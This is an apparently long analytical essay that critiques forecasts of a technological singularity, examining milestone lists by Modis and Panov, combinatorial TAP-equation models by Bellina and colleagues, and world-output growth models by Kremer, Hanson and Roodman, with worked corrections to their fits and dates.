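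Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, later counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, in a new list of 14 human milestones that starts with the domestication of fire. That is ten years before the logistic date of 2033, for which he had suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. The 28-year gap from 1995 to 2023 is also too short to fit the old curve. The rate in its formula can't exceed M·k/4, which is 0.0266 per year with his constants, so no gap should be shorter than about 38 years.

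A logistic curve fitted to the new list has its midpoint at milestone 13.71, between the internet in 1995 (milestone 13) and AI in 2023 (milestone 14), or around 2015. The 2002 paper and the 2026 paper each put the peak about ten years before their own publication. The estimated midpoint of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic moved in the same way. The comparison between the papers is rough because their lists differ, but it suggests that the data are not enough to locate a peak.

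Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050, but it will be hard to tell whether he is right because he set no rule in advance for what counts as one. For 2033 and 2078 he offered two different pairs of events. In Boyer's pair, people devastate other species and then disappear. The other pair was the cluster of technologies, followed by teleportation or the creation of life.

The decline after the peak comes from the symmetry of the formula, as it did in Yakovenko's population curve. Modis used this symmetry to conclude that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years. When he applied the method to another author's list of 13 events, the midpoint was around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, but said it must be due to chance.

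According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-term technology predictions, Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Their dispute is then entirely about the ceiling, which can't be determined from early data on a logistic curve. For computing, *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) reports that Modis's ceiling is 25 powers of ten below the level Kurzweil predicts.

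### Memory and the choice of events

People know more about recent history, so they may list more events from it. Suppose an author with no theory of acceleration picks events so that each is half as old as the one before. The gap after each event is then half the time from that event to the present, so the milestone rate is 2/(now − t), with an R² of 1. If the author instead picks three events for each tenfold range of age, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the rate is 1.87/(now − t). Both numerators are close to Korotayev's.

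The milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil list are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale of years before the present. Of the eight tenfold intervals between 100 years ago and 10 billion years ago, six contain exactly three milestones, one contains two and one contains four. Real acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of describing the more distant past in less detail, and the list alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

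If memory were the cause, the singular date should fall close to when the author wrote. The table below tests this on the last eight gaps in Korotayev's version of the list. On a hyperbola, each gap takes up the same share of the time remaining until the singular date. The right-hand column shows the singular date each gap implies on its own, using his numerator of 2.054.

| Gap | Years | Share of time left to 2000 | Share of time left to 2029 | Implied t* |
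| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture to writing | 6,093 | 55% | 55% | 3515 |
| Writing to Greek democracy | 2,470 | 50% | 50% | 2166 |
| Greek democracy to the fall of Rome | 997 | 41% | 40% | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome to printing | 901 | 63% | 61% | 2411 |
| Printing to the steam engine | 314 | 58% | 55% | 2106 |
| Steam engine to modern physics | 125 | 56% | 49% | 2032 |
| Modern physics to DNA | 50 | 50% | 39% | 2003 |
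| DNA to the internet | 45 | 90% | 57% | 2042 |

A singular date of 2000 fits the first seven gaps at least as well as 2029 does. Only the last gap puts the singular date clearly after the year in which Modis's list ends. That gap runs from 1950 to 1995, which is 90% of the time from 1950 to 2000, so the evidence for a date in the late 2020s consists of those two dates.

Those dates are open to argument. Modis's last milestone includes the sequencing of the human genome, but scientists announced the first draft only in 2000. Moving the milestone to that year changes the date implied by the last gap from 2042 to 2053. If Modis had counted the personal computer as a separate milestone in 1975, the last gap would run from 1975 to 1995 and imply a date of 2016. If he had treated DNA and the transistor as a continuation of modern physics, the gap would run from 1900 to 1995 and imply 2095.

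Decisions like these depend on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Modis defends it on the grounds that he kept only the most important events, which are comparable more or less by definition. In 2026 he added that each had transformed later development. Neither argument provides a way to test the assumption, because his only measure of importance is the gap itself. The list also gives the first orangutans the same weight as the industrial revolution. An error in weighting matters a great deal for a milestone in 1950, though hardly at all for one 16 million years ago.

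The number of milestones is a smaller problem than it seems. Korotayev describes a list by the historian Leonid Grinin that has almost twice as many transitions since the start of farming as Panov's, and a hyperbola fits it about as well. Splitting every period in the same proportions changes the hyperbola's numerator but not its singular date. The date moves when an author divides recent history more finely than the rest.

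Sagan's calendar shows how strongly a timeline's scale can affect the choice of milestones. One second of his cosmic year represents about 475 real years, and his last eleven entries, from the first Egyptian dynasty to the present, are 400 or 500 years apart. A forecaster who had only these entries would find no acceleration in almost five thousand years of recorded history. Modis noticed that the format was driving Sagan's choices and reasonably treated it as a distortion. But Sagan's was the only one of the other twelve data sets to cover the twentieth century, and its one modern entry is placed at the present. The milestones of 1900, 1950 and 1995 therefore come from Modis's own list. Because he alone chose the events that determine the singular date, including the other twelve data sets doesn't protect it from his bias.

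The starting point also affects the pattern of gaps between milestones. Modis treats the Big Bang and its associated processes as one milestone. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a separate pattern in which the universe's development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang. A list that covered this period in as much detail as human history would begin with gaps that get longer.

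### How independent are the two lists?

The best reply to these objections is that Modis and Panov made the same finding without knowing of each other's work. Korotayev had many complaints about the events and dates in both lists, and says he took the lists seriously only after he saw how closely the fits agreed. Their source lists have no item in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian science. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few match.

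This is good evidence that neither man invented the overall pattern. It also counters the suspicion that Modis's histogram created the pattern, because Panov didn't use one. It is much weaker evidence against a shared bias. Both men wrote within a few years of 2000 and looked for the steps that led to their own society, so if people describe older periods in less detail, both lists would show that bias. Both lists also begin their last gap in 1950 and end it within four years of each other, in 1991 and 1995. Because the last gap strongly influences the singular date, we should expect the two dates to be similar, even though one list ends with the internet and the other with the fall of communism.

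Panov's human milestones were also not independent of the idea he was testing, because he took his periods from Diakonov and Kapitza, who had already proposed it. Diakonov wrote in 1994 that history was accelerating exponentially towards a singularity in the near future. Kapitza proposed that each period of human development was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov's result of 2.67 falls inside that range, and he presents this as confirmation of the earlier calculations.

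The methods are not precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2029. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, and when Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists, they got 2058 for one and 2016 for the other. Korotayev himself considers the match with von Foerster's 2027 largely a coincidence.

A list from another century would be a better test than a second list from the same decade. The American historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909, and Korotayev reports that Adams got 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. The 1921 date fits the memory explanation because it is only 12 years after Adams wrote, but 2025 is close to Korotayev's own date, so Adams's calculation can't decide the matter.

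Population data are the strongest evidence that the acceleration was real, because historians don't choose population figures for being memorable. Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and Panov's milestone rate, and explains it with Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions. A few recent points dominate such a correlation on a linear scale, but the link is reasonable, and it would mean that milestones really did speed up as population grew.

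The same link to population also removes the singular date, because the rate of milestones would stop rising when population peaks. Panov's rate for 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, is one milestone in 41 years. If the rate is proportional to population, it should now be about one in 12 years, and it would reach about one in 10 years at the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion.

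## The same milestones in continuous and in discrete time

A hyperbola describes the acceleration in a list of milestones but doesn't explain it. In March 2025, Bellina and colleagues proposed that the acceleration occurs because new things arise as combinations of old ones. They also argued that the date when the curve reaches infinity is a by-product of continuous mathematics. History moves in discrete steps, they wrote, and a model that moves in steps never becomes infinite. They used such a model to forecast a milestone around 2065, several years after their continuous curve reaches infinity.

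### Combining old things to make new ones

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from existing. The TAP equation (from "theory of the adjacent possible") turns this idea into a count. If M things exist now, the number at the next step is

M(next) = M·(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ·C(M, i).

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, αᵢ is the share of those combinations that succeed, and μ is the share of existing things that disappear. The sum runs over combinations of every size up to M.

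Growth under this equation is extremely fast. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) started with two things and let every combination of two or more succeed. The count went from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸ in four steps. Losses rarely make much difference, but they can prevent the explosion. In another run, with a success share of 1%, the count exploded after 85 steps if nothing disappeared and never exploded if 1% of things disappeared at each step. The threshold was 0.5%, and even with losses of 0.4999% the count exploded after 686 steps.

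Bellina and colleagues set the losses to zero and assumed that αᵢ = αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1, so larger combinations are less likely to succeed. By the binomial theorem, the sum is then (1 + α)^M − 1. Dropping the −1 and letting the time step shrink to zero gives the continuous model

dM/dt = ν·(1 + α)^M = ν·e^(bM), with b = ln(1 + α).

The constant ν sets the time scale. Each new thing multiplies the available combinations by 1 + α, because people can try every old combination with or without it.

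If the things are milestones, dM/dt is the milestone rate. Differentiating once more gives

d(rate)/dt = b·ν·e^(bM)·dM/dt = b·rate².

This is the hyperbolic equation, so the gap between milestones is b·(t* − t), which shrinks in proportion to the time remaining until t*. The number of milestones grows only logarithmically as that time runs out.

The shape of the curve depends on the assumption that combinations can have any size. If only pairs could combine, M would be hyperbolic and the milestone rate would rise as one over the square of the time remaining. Korotayev's exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 are much closer to 1 than to 2, so the lists fit combinations of all sizes better than pairs. But an author who describes older periods in less detail would also produce an exponent of 1.

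Population growth can produce the same hyperbola without any recombination. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev (2025) reports Alexey Fomin's finding that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.8 each time from each of Panov's human milestones to the next. If population grows hyperbolically and each milestone arrives when population has grown by that factor since the last one, the time left until the singular date shrinks by the same factor at each milestone, and so do the gaps between milestones. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether recombination or population growth caused the acceleration.

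### Population, output and patents

Bellina and colleagues applied versions of the equation to several kinds of data. For population, they kept only pairs, reasoning that reproduction requires two people, which gives dN/dt proportional to N². For economic output K, they assumed growth proportional to K times population. Since population has historically been roughly proportional to the square root of output, this gives dK/dt proportional to K^(3/2).

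| Data | Equation | Fitted constant | Singular date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | d(rate)/dt = b·rate² | b = 0.513 ± 0.007 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov's milestones | d(rate)/dt = b·rate² | b = 0.608 ± 0.002 | 2016 ± 3 |
| World population, 1000–2020 | dN/dt = γ·N² | γ = (2.01 ± 0.06) × 10⁻¹² | 2084 |
| World output, 700–2018 | dK/dt ∝ K^(3/2) | δ = (1.96 ± 0.03) × 10⁻⁵ | 2048 |

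Bellina and colleagues' model of US patents is the exception because it has no singular date even in continuous form. It treats each patent as a combination of the codes that patent offices use to label its technologies, so the number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. Since the number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, patents grew exponentially over time. Patents do not create new codes in this model, so no feedback drives their number to infinity at a finite date. By contrast, *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) describes the growth of the whole US patent dataset as hyperbolic and treats a singular date as a consequence of recombination.

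Exponential growth so far doesn't rule out a later explosion. Cortês and colleagues ran a variant in which single items also evolve without combining. Growth was almost perfectly exponential, at 1% per step, until it exploded around step 210. They say the exponential phase gave essentially no warning of the explosion.

### Why 2058 and 2016 differ from the earlier dates

Korotayev got 2029 and 2027 from the same two lists by choosing the t* that made the whole curve fit best. Bellina and colleagues forced their line exactly through the last gap and fitted only the slope, so anything unusual about that gap directly affects their date.

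The earliest gaps almost entirely determine their slope. In an ordinary least-squares fit of a pinned line, each gap influences the slope in proportion to the square of its distance from the pin. The first gap, which starts 10 billion years ago, has 82% of the influence, and the first four together have 99.8%, leaving 0.2% for everything from the Cambrian explosion to the Cold War. The forecast combines this slope, which is based mostly on galaxies and early cells, with a single gap from the twentieth century.

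The published slopes are hard to reproduce. An unweighted regression on the printed dates gives slopes of about 0.58 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.63 for Panov's, which would put the singular dates at 2047 and 2014. It does give the published errors of 0.007 and 0.002. Bellina and colleagues say only that they used a linear model, so they may have weighted the data or used slightly different dates.

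Bellina and colleagues also misdated the milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil list. Modis counted years back from 2000, as Korotayev points out, but they counted the same numbers back from 2020. This moves the DNA milestone from 1950 to 1970 and the internet from 1995 to 2015. With the right dates, their slope gives 1950 + 45/0.513, or about 2038. They dated Panov's last milestones correctly, so his 2016 is unaffected. The mistake moves every forecast from the Modis–Kurzweil list by the same 20 years, so the published dates can still be used to compare continuous and discrete time.

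### How well the short-range forecasts work

Bellina and colleagues say that a reliable estimate of their singular dates is almost impossible, and that the fitted constants can predict growth only over short intervals after the last observation. This limit is sensible, but the predictions for population and output fail even over short intervals.

For population, they compare the model's predicted increase for the next year, about 120 million people, with the actual average of 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023. They describe the two as aligned, although the forecast is 60% too high. Their line passes exactly through the 2020 population, but its slope reflects a thousand years of data, mostly from before growth slowed. They also give the date an error of only 0.6 years, although the stated 3% error in γ alone contributes an error of 1.9 years.

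For output, they get a predicted increase of about 3.6% for the year after 2018 and compare it with actual growth of about 3%. This agreement comes from a missing factor of two. Their fitted curve is

K = 1/(K₀^(−1/2) − δ·(t − t₀))²,

and differentiating it gives dK/dt = 2δ·K^(3/2), but they calculated the yearly increase as δ·K^(3/2). Their curve actually requires growth of 7.2% in 2018, more than twice the real figure. With growth of 3% and the same exponent, the singular date would be about 2085.

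The output data end in 2018, where the fit leaves 27.7 years until the singular date, but the paper adds those years to 2020, so the date should be 2046, not 2048. The paper also puts world output in 2018 at 3.4 million billion dollars, more than twenty times the real total. Dividing the 3.4 million by the 169 countries in the dataset gives about 20,000, which would be a plausible income per person in dollars. The paper may have added up the countries' incomes per person instead of their total outputs, in which case the date is weak evidence about world output.

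### Can a model that moves in steps reach infinity?

Cortês and colleagues agree with Bellina and colleagues that the discrete TAP equation stays finite. Cortês and colleagues call this an "artefact of the discretisation" and treat the explosion to infinity in continuous time as the real behaviour, while Bellina and colleagues treat the infinity as the artefact.

Cortês and colleagues support their view with an argument about waiting times. When all combinations are equally likely to succeed, each new item at least doubles the options, so each wait is at most half as long as the one before. As with the doublings of a hyperbola, infinitely many waits then fit into a finite time, which is at most twice the first wait. The argument fails when the waits become shorter than one step, because the model can't add anything between steps. In one run, the formula predicted the explosion at 0.2 steps,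 but it took 4 steps in the simulation.

In their argument each step is one event, while in the discrete equation each step is a fixed amount of time. Whether a singular date exists depends on which kind of step the model uses.

Bellina and colleagues made their forecast with two update rules:

new rate = rate + b·rate²·Δt
new count = count + rate·Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step. Bellina and colleagues started at 1970 with a rate of 1/45 per year and set Δt to the current gap, so each step adds exactly one milestone. The first step takes 45 years and ends in 2015, which is not a forecast because it is the end of the gap they started from. The rate is then 0.0336 per year, or one milestone in 30 years, which puts the next milestone in 2045. The step after that takes about 20 years and ends in 2065. They call 2065 "purely speculative" but say that, because it lies beyond the continuous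 model's singular date, it shows that the concept of a singular date does not apply to the discrete model.

The original calculation stopped after two new milestones. Continuing it and comparing it with other ways of stepping through the same curve leads to a different conclusion.

**Counting along the continuous curve.** The milestone count rises by the rate at every instant. Adding up the rate from 1970 onwards, the number of new milestones by year t is

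n = (1/b)·ln(87.7/(t* − t)),

where 87.7 is the number of years from 1970 to t*. Turned around, the time remaining at milestone n is 87.7·e^(−0.513n). Each milestone leaves 60% of the time that was left at the one before. The next four milestones fall in 2005, 2026, 2039 and 2046, and infinitely many fall before 2058.

The calculation starts from a gap of 45 years, but the first gap on this curve lasts only 35 because the rate keeps rising before the milestone arrives.

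Bellina and colleagues' fitted line gives the length of each gap between milestones from the gap's start date, so a forecaster can look up one gap, move to its end and look up the next. Each gap takes up 51.3% of the time remaining until 2058 and leaves 48.7%. The first four milestones fall in 2015, 2037, 2048 and 2053. After milestone n, 87.7 × 0.487ⁿ years remain. This shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so these dates also accumulate at 2058.

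This is a discrete model with a singular date, like the one Panov fitted to his own list. Korotayev writes Panov's equation as tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ, where t* is the singular date, T is the whole period, and α is Panov's factor of 2.67 (unrelated to the α in the TAP equation). The formula includes t* even though the model contains only separate events.

**Updating the rate once per event.** In the forecast by Bellina and colleagues, Δt equals 1/rate, so the first update rule becomes

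new rate = rate + b·rate²/rate = rate·(1 + b).

Every gap is therefore the previous one divided by 1.513. Starting from 45 years, the gaps are 45, 29.7, 19.7, 13.0, 8.6 and so on, a geometric series. A series that starts at G and multiplies by q each time adds up to G/(1 − q) if q is below 1. Here q is 1/(1 + b), so the total is

G·(1 + b)/b = G/b + G.

The first term, G/b, is the time from 1970 to the continuous model's singular date, and the second adds the initial gap of 45 years, so the series ends at about 2103. The model that Bellina and colleagues used to avoid the singular date therefore also has one, 45 years later. If the same rule were applied to Panov's list, whose last gap is 40 years, the series would end in 2056.

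The extra 45 years come from updating the rate only once per milestone. If a forecaster updates it k times per milestone, the same algebra gives an end date 45/k years after t*. With ten updates per milestone, the end date is 2062, and it approaches 2058 as k increases.

If the model updates its rate once a year, so that Δt is always one year, the claim by Bellina and colleagues is correct, because the rate stays finite after any number of fixed-length steps. Until the late 2040s, the model stays within two years of the continuous count, with milestones in about 2006, 2027, 2040 and 2048. The rate first exceeds one milestone a year in 2060. It is 4 a year in 2062, 117 in 2064, 7,100 in 2065 and 26 million in 2066. The last figure has no meaningful interpretation, because each milestone is supposed to match the invention of farming.

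| Way of stepping | Each gap is the last one divided by | Next four milestones | Where the sequence ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous count | e^b = 1.67 | 2005, 2026, 2039, 2046 | 2058 |
| Fitted line, read event by event | 1/(1 − b) = 2.05 | 2015, 2037, 2048, 2053 | 2058 |
| One update per event (Bellina and colleagues) | 1 + b = 1.51 | 2015, 2045, 2064, 2077 | 2103 |
| One update per year | no fixed factor | 2006, 2027, 2040, 2048 | never, but meaningless soon after 2060 |

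(The third date in the row for Bellina and colleagues is 2064 instead of 2065 because they rounded the gaps.)

### Which steps the data support

A list of milestones shows how much shorter each gap is than the one before. The Modis–Kurzweil gaps shrink from 6 billion years to 45 years in 25 steps, by an average factor of 2.11 per step. The fitted line, read event by event, has a factor of 2.05, the closest of the three event-based factors to that average.

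The small differences between these factors compound over 25 steps. The last gap is actually 45 years. Starting from the first gap of 6 billion years, the fitted line gives a last gap of about 93 years, and an error of a factor of two is tolerable over a range of eight powers of ten. The continuous count gives about 16,000 years. One update per event, the rule behind the 2045 and 2065 forecasts, gives about 190,000 years, more than 4,000 times the true figure.

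The error in the continuous count depends on the length of each gap relative to the time remaining, and that ratio is about one half throughout the list. The mismatch per step is therefore just as large in the twentieth century as it was a billion years ago, and the continuous model doesn't closely match one update per event even in the early part of the list. Bellina and colleagues noticed the error and recommended the discrete rules as the remedy, but they attributed it to the very long gaps early in the list.

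The mismatch arises because the three rules require different values of b, and the forecasts of 2045 and 2065 come from using a value measured for one rule in another. The value 0.513 is the length of a gap divided by the time remaining when it starts. One divided by a gap is the average rate over that gap, but the continuous equation uses the rate at a single moment, which is lower than the average at the start of the gap. To reproduce the fitted line, the continuous model requires b = −ln(1 − 0.513), or 0.72, and the rule with one update per event requires b = 0.513/0.487, or 1.05. With these values, all three rules put the next milestones in 2015, 2037, 2048 and 2053 and end in 2058.

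Korotayev mentions a related result in a footnote. When Fomin dated each of Panov's rates to the middle of its gap instead of the start, the numerator of the hyperbola came out closer to 1 than to 2. The slope b is one divided by that numerator, so this change alone nearly doubles b.

The corrected slopes do not fit the combinatorial explanation well. In the continuous model, each milestone should shorten the gaps by a factor of 1 + α, and α can't exceed 1 if larger combinations are harder to make. The fitted lines imply factors of 2.05 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2.55 for Panov's, so α would have to be 1.05 and 1.55. A value of 1.05 is close enough to 1 to be consistent with combinations of every size being equally easy to make, but 1.55 would mean that larger combinations are easier. Bellina and colleagues report 0.670 and 0.837, which they interpret as the fraction of possible combinations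 that succeed, but they took both values from the uncorrected slopes.

The value of α depends on how finely an author divides history. Korotayev notes that Grinin's more finely divided list has a shrinking factor close to 1.65, while Panov's is close to 2.7. Nature's success rate at combining things doesn't depend on how a historian divides history, so α can't be a measure of that rate.

Modis's AI milestone came 28 years after the internet, which fits the forecast by Bellina and colleagues better than the fitted line. With the dates corrected to 1950 and 1995, one update per event predicts a gap of 30 years and the line predicts 22. This is a single gap, though, and the shrinking factor in the list varies a lot from one step to the next. It was 2.5 between the two gaps before 1950 and 1.1 between the next two. The average over 25 steps is better evidence about the rule, provided one rule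 held throughout.

The yearly model can't be tested in this way, because a list of milestones doesn't determine the length of a calendar step. The length matters a great deal near the end, where the rate passes one milestone a year in 2056 with monthly steps, in 2060 with yearly steps and in 2090 with ten-year steps. Choosing a one-year step means assuming that a new invention can't contribute to further inventions until the following year. Many fields do have such a delay, and models of automated research include it explicitly, but a forecaster has to measure it.

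A forecaster can therefore estimate from the list alone how much each gap shrinks. If the gaps keep shrinking by that factor, a singular date follows whether time is continuous or discrete. The singular date disappears only if the gaps stop shrinking or a delay holds back the feedback. A minimum gap seems likely, because the fitted line gives gaps of 2.5 years, 15 months and then 7 months after 2053, and it is hard to imagine changes on the scale of the industrial revolution arriving that quickly. If no gap could be shorter than ten years, for example, the milestones after 2048 would come in 2058, 2068 and 2078, without end. But the shortest gap in the list is 45 years, so the data don't show how long the minimum would be.

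Bellina and colleagues are therefore right that nothing has to happen at t*, but the reason is that their equation leaves out limits and delays. Using discrete time steps doesn't remove the date by itself.

Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend adding each new milestone to the list and refitting the constants before forecasting further ahead. With a pinned line, this mostly means replacing the last gap, because the billion-year gaps keep the slope almost fixed. If Modis's AI milestone is accepted, the last gap becomes the 28 years from 1995 to 2023, and this one addition moves the singular date by about 12 years, from 2038 to about 2050.

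They also allow forecasters to refit using estimated milestones when real ones aren't available. This is a mistake, because an estimated milestone contains no new information, and here each one would move the singular date later. Treating their forecast for 2045 as an observation moves the date from 2058 to 2073, and adding the one for 2065 moves it to 2083. Each further estimate would move it closer to 2103.

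## World output: one accelerating curve or several exponentials

World output is the total value of what people produce in a year. Economists have estimated it as far back as a million years ago, but they disagree about which equation the estimates follow. A single hyperbola fitted to them becomes infinite around the middle of this century. A series of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, stays finite, but a fourth, much faster one could follow. If growth instead sped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution, there is no past pattern from which to date a future change.

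### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the best-known explanation for hyperbolic growth. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population should improve its technology faster. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. When output rises, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence.

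In a simple version of the model, output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Technology grows at the rate g·N, where g is each person's contribution. Income per person is A·N^(α − 1), and for it to stay at subsistence, A has to grow (1 − α) times as fast as N. The growth rate of population is therefore

(dN/dt)/N = g·N/(1 − α).

This is the simple hyperbola, with a equal to g/(1 − α).

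But the mechanism doesn't guarantee a singular date. Kremer adapted his model from one that Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which growth rates rise with the logarithms of population and technology. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Lee's version gives a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. Kremer's model does reach infinity because he chose a different equation.

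To test the model, Kremer calculated the average growth rate between successive population estimates going back a million years, then fitted those rates to the population level raised to a power ε, which the model predicts is 1. He got 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that used data only up to 1960. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison supports the mechanism without relying on the exact shape of one long curve, but it can't be used to forecast a date.

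The population figures in DeLong (1998), which come largely from Kremer's sources, allow a simpler check. On an exact hyperbola, 1/N falls by a constant amount a each year, so estimates of a from different periods should match.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | a (per billion people per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.0256 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.0141 |
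| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.0021 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.0028 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.0039 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.0056 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 0.0043 |

From the year 1 to 1950, *a* stays within a factor of three while population grows fifteenfold, which supports Kremer fairly well. But growth fell by almost two thirds after the year 1, even though there were more people than ever, and the earliest value of *a* is twelve times the value for the first millennium.

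### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) describes the same history as three periods of steady exponential growth, which Hanson calls modes. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it and raised world output by a factor of a few hundred. His equation lets the modes overlap. In the fit, farming replaced hunting but industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution the smoother transition.

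Roodman's later output series shows roughly the same pattern. The table divides it at 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, boundaries chosen here for illustration.

| Mode | Growth in output | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting, from 1 million BCE | 32-fold | 198,000 years |
| Farming, from 10,000 BCE | 150-fold | 1,600 years |
| Industry, from 1500 CE | 300-fold by 2019 | 19 years (2000–2019) |

If the next growth mode is again a hundred times faster, output will double about every 70 days. Hanson describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

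Hanson bases his date on how much output grew in each mode. If a mode ends once output has grown by a factor of a few hundred, industry should be close to its end. In the table, output has already grown by a larger factor under industry than it did under farming. If the limit were 1,000-fold, industry would reach it around 2051 at the recent pace. Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

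The data contain few transitions, and farming is the only mode with both a beginning and an end in them. Hunting's start date is just the start of the series, and industry hasn't finished. The estimate of when the next mode will arrive therefore depends on one complete example.

The estimate of its speed depends on two ratios, 125 and 84 in the table. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a normal distribution, two observations give a 95% range for the next doubling time from 15 years, hardly faster than today, to 21 hours. The second ratio also depends on how one measures the industrial mode. It falls from 84 to 25 if one uses the average doubling time of output since 1500, which is 63 years.

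A sequence of exponentials can still lead to a singular date, and Roodman notes that a cascade of Hanson's revolutions would do so. If each mode lasted eight doublings and was a hundred times faster than the last, the next mode would take 18 months and all the later ones together less than six days. The modes would have an accumulation point, as milestones with shrinking gaps do.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

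Most people who fit a hyperbola to history treat it as a smooth curve and the distance of each observation from it as noise. But a plague or a lucky invention also changes what happens next, because the following century starts from a smaller or larger economy. Roodman built such shocks into the growth equation itself and described the result for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). For output Y, his equation is

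dY = (s·Y^(1+ε) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+ε))·dW.

The first term is growth from reinvested output, which is hyperbolic if ε is positive. The second is steady loss or gain at rate δ. In the last term, dW is a fresh random shock at every instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable. He acknowledges that this choice could misstate how random economic history has been.

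The equation is easier to picture in terms of X = Y^(−ε), which is 1/Y when ε is 1. Without shocks or steady losses, X falls in a straight line to zero at the singular date. Shocks turn the line into a jagged path that drifts downwards, so the date at which it reaches zero varies between simulated histories. Roodman used an existing formula for how such paths spread out to calculate how probable each output estimate was, given the one before. He then chose the constants that made the whole sequence most probable, giving the oldest estimates about a third of the weight of modern ones.

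His preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It gives an ε of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median year of 2047 for output becoming infinite (standard error eight years). With the constants held at their fitted values, his formula and published probabilities imply that output becomes infinite between about 2039 and 2059 in 90% of simulated paths.

| Data used | ε | Median singular date |
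| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred data | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred data, older output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, older output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman refitted the curve with lowered and raised output, changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and the newest by 1%. This moved the forecast date by only three or four years. Adding the observations from 2000 to 2019 moved it by 16 years, so the forecast is much more sensitive to two decades of recent growth than to large errors in the ancient estimates.

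The date also depends on the fitting method. Johansen and Sornette also used DeLong's data but got a date of about 2052, thirty years later than Roodman's fit to DeLong's series gives. Roodman complains that papers of this kind don't describe their methods precisely and don't seem to produce standard errors.

The random term lets a forecaster estimate how likely history was under the model. When the model is fitted to the million-year data, a path that starts at the output of 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of the 99 such paths that Roodman simulated took off. Under his preferred fit, a path that starts in 10,000 BCE is almost certain to take off. It seems more likely that no single set of constants covers both the time before language and the time after it than that humanity was lucky. This is partly why Roodman prefers to leave out the older data.

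The random term doesn't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Under the preferred fit, starting from output in 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is correct, and Roodman himself says infinite output would conflict with physics.

### The shortfall since 1960

For every observation, the fitted equation also gives a percentile, meaning the share of simulated paths that would have come out lower. If the equation is right, the percentiles should be scattered evenly between 0 and 100 with no pattern over time. Roodman's follow a pattern, although most fall between 40 and 60, which looks like a good fit. They rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall with each observation from 1960 onwards. When Roodman recalculated each percentile from a fit to earlier data only, the percentiles were high for the first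 century of the Industrial Revolution and low for the decades since 1960.

World output has recently grown much more slowly than the fitted hyperbola implies. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1/(ε × T), where T is the number of years left before output becomes infinite. With ε at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, output should have been growing at about 6.5% a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. A hyperbola with the same ε and the actual growth rate would become infinite around 2069. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend.

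Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the slowdown by the demographic transition, the change to smaller families as countries get richer. Kremer's feedback requires more output to lead to more people. When it no longer does, extra output doesn't add researchers and growth stops accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, adds that ideas probably get harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. On this view, it is no surprise that growth has not risen since 1880.

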